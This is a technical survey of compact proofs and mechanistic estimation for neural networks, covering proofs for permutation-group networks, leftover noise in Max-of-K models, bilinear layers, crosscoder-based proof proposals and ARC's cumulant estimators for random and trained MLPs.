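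The account fits a smaller share of networks in both of the other groups for which Wu and colleagues report bounds. The share that departs from it is 48% for S₄, the permutations of four objects, and 78% for A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, compared with 45% for S₅. Missing pairs are more common when the ρ-sets are large relative to the group. For A₅, the vectors can be the 12 corners of an icosahedron, so a complete circuit needs neurons for 144 pairs. Wu and colleagues doubled the width to 256 neurons and reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but neither change made much difference.

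All of these groups have only real irreducible representations. Modular addition has complex ones, and Wu and colleagues report only preliminary observations for such groups. Their result therefore doesn't supply the missing accuracy proof for modular addition.

They also tried to bound the loss but got no meaningful result. The margins they can prove are evidently large enough to show which answer the model picks, but too small to show that the model gives it a high probability.

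### The coset account as a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the account of Stander and colleagues in the same way, using an idealised network built by averaging the real weights over cosets. This network has a positive margin, but the bound on its distance from the real network is far larger than that margin, so the proved accuracy was 0% in every experiment. They also trained networks without a bias to give the account a better chance, but the bound was still vacuous. They did not build such a proof from the account of Chughtai and colleagues, which gives no shortcut past the ReLU layer.

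A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because a better proof might have made more use of the same insight. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. But the coset account doesn't specify much of each neuron's behaviour, so a proof based on it has to allow for many networks that don't work.

Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by altering the network and checking whether its accuracy changed as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account can't apply to it.

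| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |

The results are nearly the same, so these interventions can't distinguish a network that uses cosets from one that doesn't. The ReLU explains the last row because, as in modular addition, its linear half cancels in the sum over neurons and its absolute-value half stays the same when both signs change.

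### The same symmetry as in modular addition

Gross told Filan that the symmetry behind the integral in modular addition is "in some sense the same" as the one in the group networks, and that it inspired the work on groups. Both arguments treat a change of input as a rearrangement of the neurons. In the modular addition network, changing a + b only shifts the neurons around the circle, which doesn't affect an integral over the whole circle. In a group network, changing x or y permutes the vectors of the ρ-set, which doesn't affect the sum over all pairs of vectors.

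After that, very little remains to be proved about the idealised network. For modular addition, Gross said, the proof only has to show that the integral doesn't reverse the sign of the result. For S₅, it is enough to run the network on one input and check that the margin is positive.

In modular addition, a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases. Wu and colleagues guessed by analogy that the matrix for a neuron's output weights would be proportional to the product of the two matrices for its input weights, and they found that this held in the trained networks.

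The main difference is that a circle has infinitely many points, while a ρ-set has only a few. A finite layer can only approximate an integral over the circle, and the proved bound on the error is loose. For the four-dimensional representation of S₅, 25 neurons cover every pair of vectors, so the idealised network has no approximation error. This is probably a large part of why the group networks have an accuracy proof and the modular addition networks don't.

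The symmetry in the constant-attention transformer is also less complete, because its logits still depend on a − b. The group circuit sums over two vectors independently, one for each input, so it more closely resembles a modular addition network with separate phases for the two numbers.

Filan objected that it's unsurprising for networks trained on groups to be symmetric, since groups are the mathematics of symmetry, but that language seems quite different. Gross replied that he means symmetry in a broader sense than rotations and reflections. A network has a symmetry in this sense if some differences between inputs are irrelevant to it and it handles the remaining cases alike, as it might with synonyms. He hopes this will lead to a general procedure for compressing nonlinear layers.

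It is plausible that any network that generalises has regularities of this kind, but the proof for S₅ depends on an exact symmetry of the task, which holds for every input and determines how the idealised neurons exchange roles. Synonyms, by contrast, are interchangeable only in some contexts, and a proof would have to include the exceptions in its error bound. Departures from the ideal already made the bound useless for about half of the S₅ networks.

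### Later work

*Evaluating Explanations* cites another paper on compact proofs, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation* (Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, 2025), which its reference list gives as forthcoming. The title suggests an attempt to bring the real network closer to the idealised one through further training.

The 2026 paper *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* says the work on modular addition and groups shows that non-vacuous proofs are possible for more interesting tasks. This is correct, but only the work on groups proves anything about accuracy. The paper also examines an attention circuit, but leaves a formal compact proof for it to future work.

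Some recent papers certify internal mechanisms in larger, pretrained transformers, but they prove a different kind of statement. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a mechanism observed on one input, such as an attention pattern, persists under all small changes to that input. This resembles the local robustness checks of formal verification, applied to the network's internals. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts a description of each transformer block from a given set of prompts and attaches a certificate to each description. Its stated aim is a middle ground between full formal verification and informal interpretation.

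## Is the obstacle the nonlinearity or the leftover noise?

Compact-proofs researchers have named two different obstacles. Gross's slides on the Max-of-K models, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, list "unstructured noise" as the remaining bottleneck, while Yip and colleagues identify nonlinear layers as the bottleneck. The two claims concern different networks and different measures. An unexplained nonlinear layer makes a proof long because the layer has to be run on every input, whereas noise makes a bound loose because the proof has to assume that many small errors add up.

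Structureless noise means small leftover parts of the weights or activations in which nobody has found a pattern. It can ruin a bound even in a model with no MLP layer, as the Max-of-K models show.

### Leftovers in a network without an MLP

In a Max-of-K model, a 64 × 64 table contains the attention score of every token for every possible final token. The table is the product of four matrices: the embedding, the attention matrices Q and Kᵀ, and the embedding again. It is nearly rank one, meaning its rows are almost exact multiples of a single row. A singular value decomposition splits the table into pieces, and the singular values measure their size. Across the 151 models, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13. In the first piece, scores rise with the size of the number.

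A proof that relies on this pattern still has to bound everything else in the table. To avoid multiplying out the four matrices, Gross and colleagues split each one into one or two main pieces and a leftover matrix. They exactly calculate every product that involves a main piece and bound only the product of the four leftover matrices.

In the model they studied most closely, entries in the same row of this product differ by at most 1.85. These differences matter because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Increasing the number by one step raises the score by about 7 on the same scale (the earlier figure of 1.24 is after dividing by √32). The leftovers can therefore change the comparison between two numbers by up to about a quarter of a step. The table shows what one can prove about the leftovers.

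| Method | Largest difference within a row | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftover matrices | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Best bound without multiplying them all out | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Best linear-time bound | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

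With an error of 14 steps, the proof can guarantee that the largest number gets more attention than a smaller one only if the largest is at least 14 greater. It leads by that much in only about 40% of sequences. The proved accuracies fit this estimate. The average bound across all the models is 70.2% when the proof calculates the full table of scores, 67.5% with the better methods for the leftovers, and 31.6% with linear-time methods. An error of 390 steps is larger than the whole range from 0 to 63, so a proof based on the last row of the table would guarantee nothing.

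The linear-time methods hardly shortened the complete proof, because checking the network's copying step still took longer. The result is useful mainly because it indicates how much tightness a fully linear-time proof would lose.

### How the errors compound

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and it reaches that limit only if each matrix stretches exactly the direction that the previous one produces. For matrices with random directions, the norm of the product is typically smaller than this limit by a factor of √n, where n is the number of dimensions they share.

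Here n is 32 and there are three multiplications, so the typical reduction is a factor of (√32)³, or about 181. The four norms multiply to 1,932, and dividing by 181 gives 10.7, close to the matrix product's true norm of about 12. So the leftover matrices combine almost as random ones would, and nearly all of the excess in the bound comes from having to assume that they line up.

The excess grows exponentially with the number of matrices, and also grows with the width of the network. With vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of 32, each additional matrix would multiply the excess by 64 rather than 5.7.

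### Why the absence of structure is hard to prove

The argument in a compact proof must hold for any weights, including ones chosen to make the errors line up, so it can't assume that the leftover noise is random and use the typical value. Aligned errors may be very improbable, but the proof still has to establish that this network doesn't have them.

The obvious way to measure the errors is to multiply the four leftover matrices together. They contain 6,144 numbers, and multiplying them takes about 230,000 multiplications, so this is far from linear time. A faster check needs some reason why the errors stay small, and the matrices' random-looking entries don't provide one.

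Gross gave Filan a simpler example. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other. Confirming this for a thousand particular vectors requires computing a dot product for every pair, about 500,000 in all. Gross said that doing it much faster would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. If someone had constructed the vectors by a systematic rule, that rule could be used to prove that they are nearly perpendicular.

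Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors fail to compound. This is plausible, but the Max-of-K results don't establish it. The bounds of 43 and 5.67 in the table take a similar amount of computation, and the second comes from a better way of comparing entries within a row. Similar improvements may exist for the linear-time bound.

### With a ReLU in between

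Suppose an MLP layer has 512 neurons, each with an output weight of 1, and an explanation of the layer gets each neuron's input wrong by 0.01. With no nonlinearity, the errors add up to 5.12 if they all have the same sign, but typically only to about √512 × 0.01 = 0.23 if their signs are random.

In a linear layer, multiplying the matrices closes this gap. The product gives the errors' combined effect on the output, including every cancellation, and one calculation covers all inputs. A ReLU prevents this because it passes on a neuron's error only if the neuron is active. Errors that cancel across the whole layer may not cancel among the active neurons.

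Suppose 256 of the errors are positive and 256 are negative. The table shows the largest total error a proof would have to allow for.

| Information used in the proof | Linear layer | ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each error | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| Size and sign of each error | 0 | 2.56 |
| Size and sign, plus which neurons are active | 0 | Exact, typically about 0.11 |

The figure of 2.56 is for an input that would activate all the neurons with positive errors and none of the others. There may be no such input, but ruling it out requires knowing which sets of neurons can be active together. Without an explanation of the layer, a prover must either accept this loose bound or write a long proof that runs the layer on each input to get the figure in the last row.

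Explaining the nonlinearity should also help with the noise. In the idealised modular addition network, the active neurons of any one frequency have phases in the same half of the circle. A group of n neurons therefore has at most 2n possible active sets, and running totals around the circle would give the summed error for every set in one pass. If the 512 neurons formed four equal groups and the errors had random signs, the total error to allow for would typically be well under 1. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would work poorly when the two input numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the neurons' inputs are then so small that the errors could determine which neurons are active.

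### Are the leftovers really noise?

So far, "noise" has meant only that nobody has found a pattern in the leftovers. One can test for hidden structure by replacing them with random numbers of similar size. If the leftovers have no structure, the replacement should make no difference on average.

Gross and colleagues did this for one Max-of-K model. The entries of the four leftover matrices are close to normally distributed, as one would expect from noise. But when they shuffled the entries and multiplied the matrices again, the largest difference within a row averaged only 1.31 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. Drawing new entries from a normal distribution gave nearly the same result as shuffling.

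The errors tend to be larger where both the final token and the token receiving attention are large numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect the training data causes this. When the largest number in a sequence is high, the next largest tends to be further below it, so small errors in attention do less harm and training corrects them less.

The leftovers are therefore not purely random, but their structure isn't why the bound is loose. Shuffling a matrix's entries doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so the bound based on that norm would stay at 2,732 for the shuffled matrices, even though the true difference falls to 1.31.

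Gross has also described preliminary tests on other small models, mainly for modular addition, that point to a different conclusion. As the explanations became more compact and left out more of the network, replacing the leftovers with random numbers made the results much worse, roughly as the proved bounds get worse. This suggests that few explanations have leftovers that are truly structureless but can't be proved harmless, and that a loose bound more often means the explanation has missed something.

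If this holds up, noise is a smaller obstacle than Max-of-K suggests, and incomplete understanding a bigger one. But the evidence is thin. Gross called it very preliminary, and Yip and colleagues report no such test in their paper on modular addition. Max-of-K seems to be one of the exceptions, since Gross told Filan he recalled that replacing the table of attention scores with its rank-one part improves the network's performance.

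The secondary frequencies in the modular addition network are leftovers that clearly have a function. For most neurons, they belong to the 4% or less of the input's variance that the main frequency doesn't explain, yet they support the right answer when the main component fails. The pattern is also common in the other models that Yip and colleagues trained, where about 84% of neurons have their second-largest component at twice the main frequency.

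Yip and colleagues plotted the phases of each neuron's third-largest component and found a clear relationship only for some neurons with main frequency 12. In these neurons, the third component has frequency 36 and a phase of about three times the main phase plus π. Frequency 36 is also the secondary frequency of the neurons with main frequency 18, which may be why it is available here. The fourth-largest components show no pattern, so they are the best candidates for real noise in this network. But the plots test only for a relationship between phases, and a component without one could still affect the answer.

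Gross pointed out to Filan that the small errors left over in one calculation can come from a circuit that does something important elsewhere in the network. Replacing that circuit with random numbers would damage the network, even though the original calculation doesn't need the circuit.

### How the two obstacles combine in trained networks

The error bounds for the modular addition network give some idea of how much leftovers contribute in a ReLU layer. The network's output phases deviate slightly from twice the input phases. These deviations count as leftovers here, and they make up 13% to 24% of the proved error bound, depending on the frequency.

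This share probably understates the problem, because the bounds omit other leftovers such as the secondary frequencies. The rest of the proved error, like the Max-of-K leftovers, involves an unproved cancellation. However, it comes from the finite number of neurons and their uneven phases rather than from an unexplained part of the weights.

The networks trained on permutations show that leftover noise in a ReLU layer doesn't have to ruin a bound. Wu and colleagues run the neurons on every pair of inputs, so their proof can use the exact errors after the ReLU, but its running time is well above linear.

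Leftover noise can lengthen a proof as well as loosen its bound. When Filan asked Gross how much of the proofs for Max-of-K and group operations consists of handling error terms, Gross replied, "Essentially all of it." Comparing the idealised network with the real one takes as much computation as several forward passes.

This is the closest thing to evidence that noise dominates proof length in a network with a ReLU layer, but it doesn't separate noise from the nonlinearity. If the permutation networks had no ReLU, one could multiply out the difference between the real and idealised weights once and apply the result to every input, but because the errors pass through a ReLU, the comparison needs a separate calculation for each pair. No published result appears to show that leftover noise would dominate the length of a proof about an MLP layer on its own.

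For ReLU layers, the evidence suggests that proofs are long mainly because of the nonlinearity, and that short proofs have loose bounds mainly because we cannot prove that errors cancel. Explaining the nonlinearity removes much of the first problem but only part of the second.

There is no comparable evidence for GELU, because nobody appears to have measured or bounded how leftover errors combine in a trained GELU layer. The worst case is somewhat worse than for ReLU. GELU's slope lies between about −0.13 and 1.13, so it can slightly amplify an error or reverse its sign. In the example with 256 positive and 256 negative errors, a proof that used only their sizes and signs would have to allow for a total of about 3.2, compared with 2.56 for ReLU.

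## Can the problem be eased by changing the network, the description or the standard of proof?

Compact proofs of MLP layers are hard partly because of the choice of activation function, the form of the explanation and the demand for a worst-case guarantee. Researchers have tried changing each of these. The largest measured gains so far have come from dropping the guarantee, mostly in networks with random weights.

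### Replacing the ReLU with a product

A bilinear layer computes its neurons as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where W and V are matrices of the same shape and ⊙ multiplies the two resulting lists number by number. An output matrix then combines the neurons as usual. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the output. But each output is a sum of products of two input numbers, so one can write it as

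xᵀBx = Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

with one matrix B for each output. Stacking these matrices gives a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a third-order tensor. It describes the layer exactly for every input, with no need to ask which neurons are active.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) proposed analysing such layers through eigenvectors. One can always choose B to be symmetric, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions q₁, q₂ and so on, each with a weight λ:

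xᵀBx = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

Each output of a bilinear layer can be written as a weighted sum of squares, where each square depends on the input along one direction. For example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If a few of the weights in this sum are much larger than the rest, a few directions describe most of what the layer does for that output. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) reports such low-rank structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. The model's parameters alone were also enough to construct adversarial examples and identify small circuits in a language model.

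Replacing a ReLU layer with a bilinear one could shorten a proof considerably. Suppose the input to the layer is a sum of token vectors. With a ReLU, a checker without further insight has to evaluate every sequence. The output of a bilinear layer is a sum of terms that each involve at most two tokens, so it can be computed from a table of pairs. For four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, there are 16.8 million sequences but only 4,096 pairs.

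Some of the difficulty remains with bilinear layers. The pair table gives the average output directly, but finding the worst sequence means choosing the tokens that make the combined pair terms as bad as possible, and problems of this form are NP-hard in general. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four input numbers, and three produce products of eight. The tensor can also be larger than the weights it came from. A layer with 512 neurons and 128 inputs and outputs has about 197,000 weights, while its tensor has over a million distinct entries. Keeping only the largest eigenvectors would shrink the tensor, but a proof would then have to bound the error from discarding the rest.

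Pearce and colleagues call bilinear layers a drop-in replacement for current activation functions and describe their performance as competitive. That is a weaker claim than equal performance, and a developer would have to accept any shortfall in every model. The main objection is that a proof about a bilinear network does not apply to the ReLU and GELU networks that already exist. No one appears to have published a compact proof for a bilinear network either. The nearest precedent is Gromov's formula for modular addition with squared activations, which are the special case of bilinear layers where W and V are equal.

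### Training the noise away

A less drastic option is to keep the architecture and adjust the weights. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the small leftovers that are hard to prove negligible.

The gain could be large where several leftover matrices multiply together. Halving all four leftover matrices in the Max-of-K model would divide their product by 16, and the bound based on their Frobenius norms would fall from 2,732 to 171. A ReLU layer benefits less, because an error in a neuron's input enters the sum over neurons only once, so halving those errors halves the bound.

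Gross expects simple suppression to work only for noise that does nothing anywhere in the network. For leftovers from a circuit that has a function elsewhere, he suggested something like derandomisation, which would rearrange the weights so that quantities that now happen to cancel on average would cancel systematically. Suppression could also remove a component that only looks like a leftover, such as the one at twice the main frequency in the modular addition network.

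Gross gave no results from these projects, though the forthcoming paper by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation may contain some. Even complete success would serve only one of the two purposes of compact proofs. A developer who wants a guarantee can deploy the fine-tuned network, but someone who wants to test an explanation of the original network learns much less, because fine-tuning makes the explanation true of the fine-tuned network.

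### Proofs built from crosscoder features

With either change, a person still has to work out what the network does. Gross hopes to automate this with crosscoders. A crosscoder takes a token's residual-stream vectors from all layers, joined into one long vector, and learns to reconstruct them from a long list of numbers called features, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. The time spent training it doesn't count towards proof length. The proof then has four steps:

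1. Record which features are active on every token of a dataset, and how strongly.
2. Decode the features straight to the last layer and compute the logits from there. This gives the performance that the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.
3. Decode the features to the first layer and measure how far the result is from the real embeddings.
4. Bound how much the layers in between could add to this error.

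Doing the fourth step separately for every data point would save no computation over running the model. Gross therefore proposes running each feature through the network on its own and adding up the results, which is valid only if the features don't interact. At a ReLU, this means the ReLU of a sum must be close to the sum of the ReLUs.

If two features contribute a and b to a neuron, ReLU(a + b) equals ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) when a and b have the same sign. If the signs differ, adding the ReLUs is off by the smaller of |a| and |b|. The proposed interaction measure similarly divides the smaller contribution by the larger one and averages the ratio over the dataset. A ratio near zero means that one feature largely determines the neuron's output.

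Bounding every pair of n features takes about n² forward passes, while brute force takes one pass per token. With 10,000 features, the dataset would need more than 100 million tokens before the proof saved any compute, and the proof still requires computing logits for every token.

Filan asked why checking pairs of features should be enough, since three or five features might interact in ways that no pair does. Gross replied that larger sets give tighter bounds and longer proofs, and that pairs are a sensible default because they identify the strongest feature at each neuron. Without pairs, a proof would have to treat every active feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, that leaves 99 full-sized error terms, and Gross expected the resulting bounds to be terrible.

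Pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a proof that uses only the sizes of the weaker features' contributions still has to assume they all act in the same direction.

If the features interact strongly, the bound that takes little compute will be vacuous, and tightening it will make the proof nearly as long as brute force. Gross anticipated this and mainly wanted the method to show where the bound fails. At neurons with large interaction ratios, the crosscoder leaves something unexplained and more interpretability work is needed.

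The project's 2025 write-up was a proposal that defined the measures but reported no measurements and no bound for any model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* didn't supply a formal proof either. A finished proof would cover only the dataset used to construct it, whereas the proofs for Max-of-K and permutations cover every possible input.

If one assumes that the features are statistically independent, the number of forward passes grows with n instead of n², but the result is an estimate and no longer a bound.

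### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment, makes this trade deliberately. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether there is a general way to derive estimates by reasoning about a computation's structure. The presumption is that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, which changes the estimate. ARC calls the result a heuristic argument or, more recently, a mechanistic estimate.

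In a small example, two neurons output ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), where x and y each follow a standard normal distribution. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies another ReLU. The task is to find this neuron's average output.

Each of the two outputs has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If they are independent, their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. Treating the difference as normally distributed gives an average of 0.399 × √0.682 = 0.329 after the final ReLU. The table compares this estimate with the true average for three relations between x and y, and with an estimate that accounts for the covariance of the two outputs.

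| Relation | True average | Presuming independence | Using the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y independent | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| y = x | 0 | 0.329 | 0 |
| y = −x | 0.399 | 0.329 | 0.399 |

A proof that used only the distribution of each neuron's output separately would have to allow for any average between 0 and 0.399. The heuristic argument gives 0.329, which is reasonable if the two neurons are unrelated and badly wrong if they are copies of each other. The error in the first row arises instead because both neurons output zero a quarter of the time, so the difference isn't normally distributed. This matters less in a wide layer, because a sum of hundreds of small independent terms is close to normal.

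### Random MLPs

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this calculation to whole networks. Its algorithm estimates a particular MLP's average output over normally distributed inputs from the MLP's weights, without running the network.

It does so by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from normal. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input, updates them at each matrix multiplication and activation function, and reads off the mean at the end. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K is more accurate but takes more computation.

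Matrix multiplications are easy, because cumulants transform by simple multiplication. At a ReLU, the algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials chosen to fit it well under a normal distribution. For two neurons whose inputs have variance 1 and covariance c, the series for the covariance of their outputs begins

0.25c + 0.08c²

In a random network of width 256, the correlation c between two different neurons is typically around 1/16. The first term of the series is then about 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so the later terms can safely be dropped. For the covariance of a neuron with itself, c is 1 and the later terms matter, so the algorithm treats repeated neurons separately. When the researchers removed this separate treatment and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

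The algorithm is faster than sampling for wide networks of modest depth. At a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where n is the width and ε² is the mean squared error. The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove this for polynomial activation functions, on average over random weights. They believe the proof extends to general activation functions, but the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

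In experiments at width 256, using the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for networks with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results for GELU were qualitatively similar to those for ReLU. Quantitative results about GELU layers are rare, but this one is an estimate for random weights and is not a proof about any particular layer.

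Operation counts somewhat overstate the method's efficiency. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

The algorithm's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling gives little information about probabilities below 1 in 5,695, but the algorithm's relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller.

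### Deeper networks

Cumulant methods lose their advantage as depth grows, because each layer adds error. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. ARC launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd in 2026 to encourage improvements.

The contest's first phase used random ReLU networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the published entries suggest that sampling works better on them. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the write-ups, reports that a method tracking only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Going to third order improved accuracy 46-fold at four layers but only 1.3-fold at 32. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another entrant describes switching from an analytic estimator to an improved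 sampler that scored 23 times better.

These figures are self-reported, and the leading entries have not published their methods, so nobody outside those teams knows whether the entries use sampling. Some entrants also combined the approaches. One used an analytic estimate of the sixth layer to correct for sampling error, which cut the variance by a factor of 2.4.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and accepts submissions until 17 October 2026. The ratio of depth to width is 1/64, down from 1/8 in the first phase and the same as in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, where cumulant methods clearly beat sampling. If the conjectured scaling is right, cumulant methods should do much better in the second phase than in the first.

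### Trained networks

Random weights are the easy case because they have no structure for the estimate to miss. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and an algorithm that drops all of them will then be inaccurate.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, shows how quickly the difficulty grows. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent ReLU networks, which reapply the same layer for each number in a sequence. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number.

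The smallest network has two neurons, 10 parameters and sequences of two numbers. Its output is linear within each of a handful of regions, so ARC could check the regions one by one. In two of them, the coefficients of the two numbers agree only to about one part in 2,048. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

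The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters. Checking every region separately would already be too much work, so ARC used approximate symmetries to merge cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

ARC has not managed to match sampling on a trained network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It found that one neuron approximately holds the largest number seen up to the previous step, and that several others hold the maximum with one recent number left out. The researchers generalised this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reaches 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections that nobody has explained, and the analysis doesn't account for the error in its approximations. The same two gaps hold back compact proofs. ARC says an estimate as good as sampling for this network would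 be a major research breakthrough.

ARC has made more progress on an easier kind of trained network, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The method in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) approximates the layer by a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as extra information. The remaining problem was an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients, which ARC could approximate by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

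### When the explanation is wrong

A heuristic argument can be wrong by any amount if the weights contain structure that the estimator doesn't account for, as in the example where the two neurons were copies of each other. Someone could plant such structure deliberately, or it could arise during training.

ARC replies that the estimator should receive an explanation along with the weights. It conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, with which a mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It reasons that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause, which the explanation can point to.

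Stated this simply, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second, randomly chosen input and requiring estimates to be good on average over that input, since a short explanation can't list an answer for every case.

Because an explanation is of little use unless someone can find it, ARC also proposes a version in which a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking no more time than the training. This helps less when only the finished weights are available. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that analysing trained networks, or networks chosen by an adversary, will require access to the process that selected their weights.

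The estimator also doesn't check whether the explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable because it is aiming for an accuracy guarantee that would hold on average over the randomness of training. Requiring a check would multiply the allowed running time by the number of parameters, which is infeasible for a large model.

Heuristic arguments differ most from compact proofs when the explanation is mistaken. A compact proof then gives a low bound, while a heuristic argument gives a wrong number with no sign that it is wrong. Running some samples can catch a large error in an estimated average, but not in an estimate for very rare events, where heuristic arguments are most useful.

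The principle remains a conjecture. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the group's executive director says that all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

### Plain random sampling

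Sampling is very hard to improve on if the only aim is to know a network's average accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 73,000 random inputs are enough to estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a larger error. This holds for any network and any number of possible inputs. The Max-of-20 models have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and the best compact proof for these models gives an average accuracy bound of 88.4%.

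Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare failures. If none of N random inputs fails, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million samples. Structure could help, as in ARC's example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each probability separately takes a few million samples in total, whereas observing all three conditions together would take around 10¹⁸.

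Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare event, then corrects for the oversampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, it gave the best estimates in earlier experiments by ARC researchers, although methods that use a model's internals also beat naive sampling.

Sampling also can't measure how good an explanation is, because it doesn't use one. Gross told Filan that proofs might be most useful as a target for an automated interpretability system, since a short proof with a tight bound is hard to fake. A plausible label for a neuron is much easier to produce without understanding.

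Sampling could still play a part inside a proof. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in a leftover matrix product and inferring that the rest are small. Gross liked the idea and said he was looking for someone to work on it. He warned, though, that the same matrices can appear in several paths through a network, which complicates any claim of independence. He sees heuristic arguments similarly, as combining proofs for the structured parts of a network with statistical estimates for the parts that look random.

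The Max-of-K leftovers suggest how much this could help. Multiplying the four leftover matrices by a random vector, one matrix at a time, takes a single pass over their 6,144 entries. The squared length of the result equals, on average, the squared Frobenius norm of the full product. Twenty random vectors would determine the norm to within a factor of two with more than 99.9% confidence. Since the true norm is about 12, this would bound the differences within a row by about 34, compared with 97 for the best linear-time proof.

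The shortcut works because the product is linear, so a few random vectors are enough to estimate the overall size of the matrix. With a ReLU between the matrices, each random vector tests only one input, and the method becomes ordinary sampling.

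## How much of an MLP's behaviour do reverse-engineered accounts capture?

The answer depends heavily on the measure used. Five measurements of the main modular addition network that Yip and colleagues studied give very different impressions of how well the network is understood.

| Yardstick | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in a neuron's input explained by one frequency | Over 96% for most neurons | Whether the weights have the described form |
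| Variance in the logits explained by the clock formula | 98% | Whether the formula describes the outputs |
| Variance in the logits explained by the pizza formula | 86% | The same, for the other formula |
| True error of the integral approximation | 3% to 5% | Whether the sum over neurons is close to the integral |
| Proved error of the integral approximation | 48% to 70% | How much of that closeness follows from a short calculation |

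The first row describes the ReLU's inputs, so it would be the same if the network applied a different function to them. It also makes the leftover components look small, because variance scales with the square of a component's size, so a component with 4% of the variance is about a fifth as large as the main one.

A good fit to the logits doesn't guarantee that a network gets the right answers. Suppose the logits follow the clock formula exactly, with equal weight on the network's four frequencies. For every pair of numbers, we then lower the right answer's logit and raise its strongest competitor's until the two just change places. Each moves by about a quarter of the right answer's original logit, and the other 57 stay the same. The clock formula still explains 98% of the variance, but the network now gets all 3,481 answers wrong. Running the real network on every pair shows that it gets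 them all right.

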